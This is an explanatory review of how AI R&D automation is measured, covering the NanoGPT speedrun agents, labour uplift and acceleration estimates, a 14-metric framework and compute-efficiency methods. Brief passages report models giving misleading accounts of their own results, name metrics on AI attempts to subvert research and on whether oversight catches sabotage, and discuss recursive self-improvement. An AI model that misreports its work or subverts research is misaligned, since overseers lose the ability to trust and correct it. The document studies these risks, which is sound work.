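# Measuring how much of AI research is automated: compute savings, AI-designed experiments and comparisons of human and AI teams

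## What AI research consists of and what can be measured about its automation

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of the work of developing AI, from single coding tasks to whole research projects. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are openly trying to achieve it. Much of the interest in measuring it comes from a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and so produce more capable systems, which then improve the software further. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such a loop could bring the benefits and dangers of AI sooner and leave fewer people in a position to check the work. Measuring how much of the research AI already does is not enough to determine how much faster AI improves as a result.

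A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps until the model predicts text or performs tasks well. Inference means using the trained model to produce answers. Compute is the amount of computation that training or inference uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) or in hours of time on specialised chips. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An agent is a model that works through a job by itself, writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

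### A small project, stage by stage

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They adapted this division from *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Owen conducted the interviews for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

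The NanoGPT speedrun is a convenient case to follow through the stages. In this public contest, created by the researcher Keller Jordan, contestants train a small language model of 124 million parameters until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. In the main version, the fastest to reach that loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips wins. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the contest's history in April and counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors, who had cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. Another version fixes everything except the optimiser (the rule that decides how to change the parameters at each training step) and some related settings, and counts the steps needed to reach the same loss.

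In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on the optimiser version of the speedrun for two weeks. They used idle chips belonging to Prime Intellect, which trains AI models. Claude Code finished with a record of 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990. Who did what varied a good deal from stage to stage.

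**Choosing ideas.** AI did part of this stage, but people produced the new methods. Prime Intellect's staff set the goal. Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of the first set of instructions, which covered the contest's rules and how the agents should work. Within those limits, the agents decided what to try. They were good at combining published methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline. One of the early human records, by contrast, introduced Muon, an optimiser later used in the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

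**Designing experiments** means turning an idea into code and settings. The agents did all of this work but made some mistakes. A new optimiser often needs a different learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step), and the agents sometimes gave up on an optimiser without looking for one. Prime Intellect suspected that they had discarded some good methods this way.

**Running experiments.** The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 chip-hours. People intervened about 100 times, mostly just to see what an agent was working on. Some of the other interventions were restarts, because Claude Code kept stopping to ask for direction despite instructions to continue. It was idle for about 22 hours in its first session alone.

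**Analysing results.** Two training runs with the same recipe but different random starting points, or seeds, end with slightly different losses, so a small gain may be luck. In August 2026 Prime Intellect published a larger experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, with 153 runs across 18 models. The weaker models rejected whole families of methods after a bad result on one seed. The stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and much of the difference between them came from this last stage, analysing results.

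Automation of a research stage is better described by degree than as a yes or no. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are a matter of judgement, but on this scale the speedrun agents would get perhaps a 4 for running experiments and a 2 or 3 for choosing ideas.

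All eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 expected this unevenness, with automation over the next five years concentrating on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two of them also predicted that agents would build and run experiments from a plain-language description within those five years. Prime Intellect's agents were doing this, at least on a small model, less than two years after the interviews.

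### Share of work, labour uplift and acceleration

Someone who says that AI now does most of the research at a company could have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure is the share of work done by AI, which can be counted in tasks, working hours, lines of code or experiments. The result depends heavily on what is counted. In the two-week speedrun experiment, agents accounted for close to 100% of the training runs but almost none of the new methods that worked. The share may be hard to measure even in a fully public contest. METR found that four of the 77 speedrun records credited AI agents, each time alongside a human, but it could not tell how much the human had steered the agent or how many attempts had failed first.

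Labour uplift is the factor by which AI would have to speed up every part of a researcher's work to increase useful output as much as it actually does. In May, METR (2026) distinguished the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose now, and the gain in value. The time saved on the tasks people choose now can be much larger than the gain in value, because people take on tasks that take little effort with AI. For example, people at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks (Kwa, 2026). AI may make such a task twenty times faster without adding much to the research. Kwa was writing for himself, not for METR, and some of his colleagues there disagree with his conclusions.

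Acceleration of progress is the present rate of capability improvement divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. A value of 2 means that models now gain in six months what used to take them a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a main estimate of roughly 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. These figures are as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Factors other than automation can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

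These numbers can be far apart. In an imaginary laboratory, for example, one research lead and nine engineers each work 40 hours a week. The lead spends the week reading results and choosing one new experiment. The engineers spend it building and running the experiment the lead chose the week before. The laboratory therefore completes one experiment a week.

Now suppose that AI takes over all the engineers' work and does it in an hour. It now does work that used to take 360 of the laboratory's 400 weekly hours, or 90%. But the lead still takes a week to choose an experiment, so the laboratory still completes one a week. Each result arrives a few days sooner, which may help the lead a little, but the labour uplift is barely above 1.

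The result would be very different for a researcher who works alone, and who spends 4 hours of the week choosing an experiment and 36 building it. If AI takes over the 36 hours, this researcher can choose ten experiments a week instead of one. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *s* of one person's time by a factor *b*, and every project needs the same mix of work, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*b*)

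which comes to nearly 10 when *s* is 0.9 and *b* is very large. So a 90% share is compatible with an uplift of 1 or of 10, and what decides it is whether the time that AI frees can go into the stage that holds everything else up. The engineers in the first laboratory could not do the lead's job.

A tenfold labour uplift would not make progress ten times as fast, because ten experiments need about ten times as many chip-hours as one. Kwa's estimates for Anthropic illustrate the difference. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, the labour uplift under a standard economic model would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. (Kwa's central guess is 2.5, because some of the extra code is probably wordy or of little value.) Kwa then applies Ryan Greenblatt's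 rule of thumb, which raises labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With a labour uplift of 2.8 and no change in compute, research overall would go about 1.8 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues also worry that a small rise in the share of work done by AI could accompany a large increase in the pace of research. If AI in the imaginary laboratory learned to do the lead's job too, its share would rise only from 90% to 100%, but the number of experiments would then depend only on the supply of chips and the speed of the AI, and no longer on anyone's working hours. Someone tracking only the share would have seen a much larger rise in the earlier case, when the pace hardly changed.

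### Fourteen metrics in four groups

Chan and colleagues propose a framework of 14 metrics, sorted by data source. Some concern the extent of automation, some the pace of progress, and many concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research.

| Group | Where the data come from | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests under controlled conditions | #1 AI performance on research tasks; #2 comparisons of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams; #3 tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; #4 tests for behaviour that developers did not intend; #5 compute efficiency |
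| Survey-based | Questions to staff | #6 AI use and productivity gains; #7 AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | Monitoring of daily work | #8 how researchers spend their time; #9 defects in AI-generated work; #10 attempts by AI to subvert the research |
| Organisational | Accounts, staffing and policies | #11 number of researchers and spread of their performance; #12 distribution of compute; #13 compute as a share of R&D spending; #14 what AI may do without human approval |

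Three of these bear most directly on how much of the research AI does and what difference it makes. Compute efficiency (#5) is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The speedrun is a similar measure on a small scale, with a fixed target loss of 3.28 that takes fewer resources to reach over time. The distribution of compute (#12) is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, service to customers and internal inference, which means running models for its own staff and agents. If internal inference grows faster than service to customers, AI is probably doing more of the company's research. The team comparisons (#2) give the same tasks to AI alone, humans alone and humans with AI. Prime Intellect's August experiment covers part of this, since it compared AI working alone with a human record but had no mixed teams. The best run, by Anthropic's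 Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record.

Tracking several metrics together helps because each can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Compute efficiency may improve because the training data got better, or because a company trained larger models, on which some methods work better. Compute may take a growing share of the research budget (#13) only because the company paid for one enormous training run, which would show up in the distribution of compute. Some pairs of metrics can also give a company cause for concern that it might not see in either alone, for example if AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions (#7) while reviewers find more defects in its work (#9).

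The metrics also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the thing it is meant to track, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Chan and colleagues count AI's scores on research tasks (#1) and the team comparisons (#2) as leading indicators, because AI has to be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. Many of the others, including headcount, researchers' time and the distribution of compute, lag because they reflect automation that has already happened. By the time they look alarming, there may be much less room to respond. Compute efficiency also lags, because it registers an improvement only after a person or an AI agent has found it.

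Leading indicators are early but imprecise. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague objectives, long projects and coordination with other teams, so a rising score is a sign that automation is getting closer but a poor guide to how close it is. Benchmarks also cover some stages of research far better than others. Most of those that Chan and colleagues found test software engineering, but the imaginary laboratory would most need a test of how well AI chooses experiments, because that stage is its bottleneck.

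## Three views of how far automation has gone, and where they part

People who study AI R&D automation disagree about how much the remaining human work matters. Some think AI is already speeding up progress substantially. Others think AI has taken over much of the execution, but that research judgement, compute for experiments or human organisation still limits how fast research progresses. A third group thinks nobody can tell from the existing data.

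### The case that AI is already speeding up progress

One objection to this view is that people still choose which problems to work on, and that choice matters most. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reply that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at that. On this account, progress depends mainly on how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

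Favaro and Clark also think that research would speed up even if AI never acquired good judgement, because each person could direct far more work. By the formula in the previous section, if choosing directions used to take 5% of a researcher's time and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could work 20 times as fast. For the gains to keep compounding past that point, AI would have to take over some of the 5% too. Favaro and Clark suggest that it might, since models used to be bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and then got good at both. They concede that a large gap in judgement remains, and that it is unclear whether present training methods can close it.

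METR's assessment of Anthropic gives this view some outside support. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result.

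Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. The company meets this threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

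She then works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for progress to double:

1. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute efficiency gain. Faster researchers improve only the efficiency. Suppose that training compute and efficiency each used to double once a year, so that effective compute doubled twice. For effective compute to double four times a year, with training compute still doubling once, efficiency has to double three times. It must therefore improve three times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
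2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. With the same compute, efficiency then improves in line with the square root of labour, so making it improve two to three times as fast takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. Faster progress uses these up sooner, and keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of it, Cotra guesses that the uplift has to be about 10.

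She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. The bubble would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

But Cotra infers the labour uplift of 10 from the estimate that the pace has doubled, so the squaring in step 2 magnifies any error in that estimate. If training compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, the first two steps give labour uplifts of about 2.6 and 25 at the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3. Kwa's guess of 2.5 for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 would fit the low end.

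A large uplift matters so much to Cotra because better AI and faster research could reinforce each other. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. It may not compound, because each round of improvements has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding the next (step 3).

### The case that something else still sets the pace

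Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, call AI "far from automating AI R&D", although they also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. They draw on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can find a new training method as good as one in a paper it has not seen. They see execution as a bottleneck in addition to a lack of ideas, since even models that already had the method could not fully reproduce its gains. The models' reports of their own results were also misleading, so a person has to check everything.

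Checking the AI's work could cancel much of the benefit. The researcher working alone in the previous section needed 40 hours for an experiment without AI and 4 when AI did the building. If checking took another 16 hours, the researcher would finish two experiments a week instead of ten.

Another argument concerns the kind of task on which AI has improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a program can score every attempt, so an agent can make a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a program can't score much of research, such as deciding which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle a question, or when to give up on an approach and start over. They think today's agents can do the engineering but struggle with these decisions.

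Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason to expect such a gap. Companies now train models by having a program check their answers and reinforcing whatever led to the correct ones, which favours the tasks that a program can check.

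Favaro and Clark could accept all of this and still expect rapid progress, if most progress comes from work with a clear score, such as making training faster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what moves AI research forward, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on what AI can do.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the limit is experiment compute, because however fast researchers become, they will still need chips to run their experiments. Favaro and Clark accept that chips or electricity could become the constraint, but they think progress is unlikely to stall because none of the capabilities they can measure has slowed down yet.

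Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and institutions change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to shorten them. This claim is about society, so it could be true even if METR is right about Anthropic. Something similar happens inside Anthropic, though, where Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

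### The case that existing data cannot settle it

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards superintelligence, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas.

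The two groups often misunderstood each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four. The last column of the table applies each model to the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic more than a year after the workshop.

| Model | What happens as AI takes over more of the work | What a doubled pace would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, "explosion" | Each improvement helps AI to make the next, and bottlenecks soon give way | The compounding has begun, and the pace will keep rising |
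| Productivity multiplier, "fizzle" | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further gains | The speed-up is temporary |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some activities, but those it cannot automate hold back the whole | The pace will level off as the remaining activities come to dominate |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do | Progress may stay fast, with people still central to it |

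A doubled pace is compatible with all four, although they imply very different futures. More generally, Toner and colleagues found that both groups had assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. For example, the best models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models lacked good software tools and would catch up quickly once they had them.

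Evidence of success is also ambiguous. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, some people will expect each automated task to help automate the rest. Others will think that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means it will sooner reach the ones it can't do. As long as no major bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to tell whether one exists but hasn't taken effect yet.

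The most useful evidence may come too late. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and AI may show little progress on them until shortly before it can automate everything. As a partial substitute, they suggest tracking how quickly AI improves at engineering and running experiments. Chan and colleagues proposed their 14 metrics because they too were dissatisfied with existing data, which may not reflect how much work companies have handed over to AI.

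This pessimism applies more to forecasts than to the present, and people can say beforehand what would change their minds. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had raised its staff's productivity as much as working four times faster at everything would, but commits to expecting advanced AI much sooner if that proved true. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment did lead many people to expect faster progress.

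### Six questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to six questions, each of which calls for a different measurement.

1. **Has progress sped up?** A capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, makes it possible to compare the present rate of improvement with an earlier one. Changes in compute efficiency provide a second measure. Salvaggio's objection applies to the index, because models could improve faster on the tasks that benchmarks cover without improving faster at open-ended work.

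2. **Is AI the cause?** More compute or more staff could also speed up progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview, improved so much because the company used unusually large amounts of compute, in which case the pace might later fall back. Compute efficiency helps to separate better methods from bigger training runs. It gives no indication of whether a person or an AI found the better method, so answering this question also takes records of who contributed what.

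3. **Who chooses the experiments?** The most direct measurement is the share of research compute that runs AI-designed experiments. Toner and colleagues suggest that the split between human-designed and AI-designed experiments could show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research judgement. The answer depends on whether AI has to choose the question, the method or only the settings for an experiment to count. Prime Intellect's speedrun agents, for example, would pass the second and third of these tests but not the first.

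4. **Do humans still add value?** Three-arm comparisons, of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams, bear on this most directly. If the mixed teams stop doing better than AI alone, people no longer add anything on those tasks. They might still be adding something elsewhere, as the expanding-pie model predicts, so it also matters whether researchers keep moving on to new kinds of work.

5. **Do faster researchers mean faster progress?** This calls for separate measurements of labour uplift and acceleration, together with data on experiment compute. Cotra's method assumes a relationship between them in order to get from one to the other, so it cannot test that relationship.

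6. **Can outsiders trust company data?** Evaluators with access to a company's internal records can compare them with its public statements. Timed experiments can provide a check on what staff say about their own productivity.

The last question affects the answers to all the others. Toner and colleagues say company disclosures are patchy because companies have little incentive to collect the data, the data may be commercially sensitive, and companies may publish selectively to attract investment. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. On the other hand, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) records that METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed a job offer from the company that one of its team members had declined.

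A company may also have reasons to understate its progress, or at least to sound surer than it is. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

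Survey answers can be poor evidence even when they are candid. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and how hard it is for people to judge how much AI helps them.

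## How compute savings at fixed performance are calculated

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a year later trains another to the same benchmark score with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute efficiency gain is the old compute divided by the new compute at equal performance, so here it is 4. A yearly gain *G* converts into two other common forms:

percentage reduction = 100 × (1 − 1/*G*)

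halving time in months = 12 / log₂ *G*

A gain of 4x is therefore a 75% reduction, or a halving time of six months.

Chan and colleagues define their metric as the yearly percentage reduction in compute, but acceleration is hard to see in a percentage. Gains compound, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If the company began to halve its compute every three months instead of every six, the gain would rise from 4x to 16x, but the reduction would rise only from 75% to 94%. Doubling the pace again would bring the gain to 256x and the reduction to 99.6%.

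The two compute figures needed for the division are hard to get. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, and hardly anyone stops training a new model when it matches an old model's score. Researchers have therefore retrained models themselves, fitted formulas to published results, or put many benchmarks on a single scale.

### Retraining old and new designs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, as their target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks on the same photographs, mostly with the recommended settings, and noted when each one first matched that score. They calculated the compute each network had used by that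 point by multiplying the number of operations per photograph by the number of photographs in one pass through the collection and by the number of passes.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the seven years between the two models, the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7x a year. Efficiency in machine translation improved much faster, by 61x in three years.

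Even when experimenters control the retraining, small choices can change the measured gain. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly for the newer networks instead of in sudden steps. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, with little effect on the networks' final accuracy.

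*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the effect of better training data separately from that of better recipes (the model's design, its optimiser and its settings). Patel and Han chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained language models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2025 dataset gave a 12.0x gain over the 2019 one, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7x gain over its 2019 counterpart. Together they gave about 15x, or 1.57x a year, which is less than the 44x obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

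### Fitting a trend to published models

Retraining is too expensive for the largest models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead used published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The measure of performance was each model's loss on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss *L* from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

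*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*T*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants to fit.

The next step adds time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced *N* and *T* with "effective" amounts that grow by a constant factor each year, even if the real amounts stay the same:

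*N*(effective) = *N* × e^(*g* × years)

*T*(effective) = *T* × e^(*h* × years)

The fit then finds the values of *g* and *h* that best explain why newer models outperform older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *T*, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

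The real estimate was close to this, at 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3). That is about 2.7x a year, which people often round to 3x. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of 22,000x. This well-known figure is more than twice the largest gain they observed in their data.

The formula assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Bigger training runs and better methods have tended to arrive together, so it is hard to tell which improved the results.

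### Building a capabilities index

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to how well a model writes software or solves mathematical problems. Benchmarks test these skills more directly, but they often saturate within a year or two, when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. A capabilities index gets around this problem because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if enough other models were tested on both.

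Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *s* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Ho, Denain and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

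Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Such differences can be lost in a single number, and the software score may be more relevant to automating AI research.

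The index itself uses no information about compute, so turning it into a compute saving takes another formula, in which *F* is the model's training compute in FLOP:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. Their average estimate was 0.168. They attribute the rest of a model's capability to *b*, the quality of its methods and data, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To match one year of that improvement with compute alone, a company would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

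That gives a central estimate of 6x a year, but it depends heavily on *k*. The LLaMA 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of 4x, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20x. Allowing for statistical error as well, the estimate ranges from 1x (no gain) to 50x.

An index also needs benchmarks that connect old models to new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar index to 782 models, begins with ten "anchor" benchmarks that make this connection and can still separate recent models. The index is far more precise for some models than for others, with standard errors from 0.033 to 3.337 and a median of 0.135, so a comparison between two particular models may be very unreliable.

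### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher avoided most of these assumptions. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.) For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Based on a weighted average of the slopes, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by about 60x a year.

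Each line is based on only a few models, so a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or more than 240 million times. Ho lists the median of Scher's estimates as 16x and his overall guess as 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach found a gain of only 1.6x a year in the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants compete on time, but he estimates that they saved almost all of it by doing fewer operations, and that doing operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. He treats the starting recipe as a stand-in for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and spreads a total gain of about 30x over the seven years since then. If he had counted from the start of the contest in May 2024,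 the same records would have given a gain of more than 6x a year.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 8.4 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capabilities index and training compute | 6x (1x to 50x) | 4.6 months |
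| MIRI | Lowest compute to reach each capability level | 60x | 2 months |
| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 17 months |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and datasets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x | 18 months |
| Ho | Overall judgement, February 2026 | 10x (2x to 50x) | 3.6 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x, and Eli Lifland's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is about 6.3x. Ho thinks the evidence is "pretty shoddy", but he believes compute requirements fall several-fold a year because results from quite different methods support this. His guess of 10x is higher than most measurements partly because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. There is little public data on how much compute post-training uses, so the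 measurements largely leave it out.

These differences greatly affect forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in the answer, and existing estimates of that rate differed by a factor of ten.

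### Training savings and inference savings

All the estimates in the table are for training. An inference saving is a fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, and Chan and colleagues want companies to report it separately. One reason is that a company can trade one kind of saving for the other. It might, for example, use four times as much compute to train a smaller model that needs half as much to run. The training "gain" would then be 0.25x and the inference gain 2x.

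Companies often use extra training compute to make their models cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han, they train their leading models on up to 100 times as much data, relative to model size, as would minimize training cost. With reasoning models, the trade-off is reversed. On some benchmarks, the move to reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, but these models use far more compute for each answer.

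Most evidence on inference comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips. Counting only open models, which any company can offer, and removing the fall in chip prices left a gain of about 3x a year.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this matches the 3x Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for training only by coincidence. He attributes the inference gain mostly to distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that the record for inference is shorter than the decade of data available for training. However, older data on image recognition do show similar rates for training and inference. Hernandez and Brown found an 18x inference gain in five years at AlexNet's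 level of accuracy, a halving time of 15 months.

Inference savings directly affect automation because they let a company run more AI agents on the same chips. Tadepalli compares these savings to population growth among automated researchers.

### Gains that depend on scale

A yearly gain is easiest to interpret if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

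To reach an easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. (In the first version of the paper, which Chan and colleagues quote, the advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶.)

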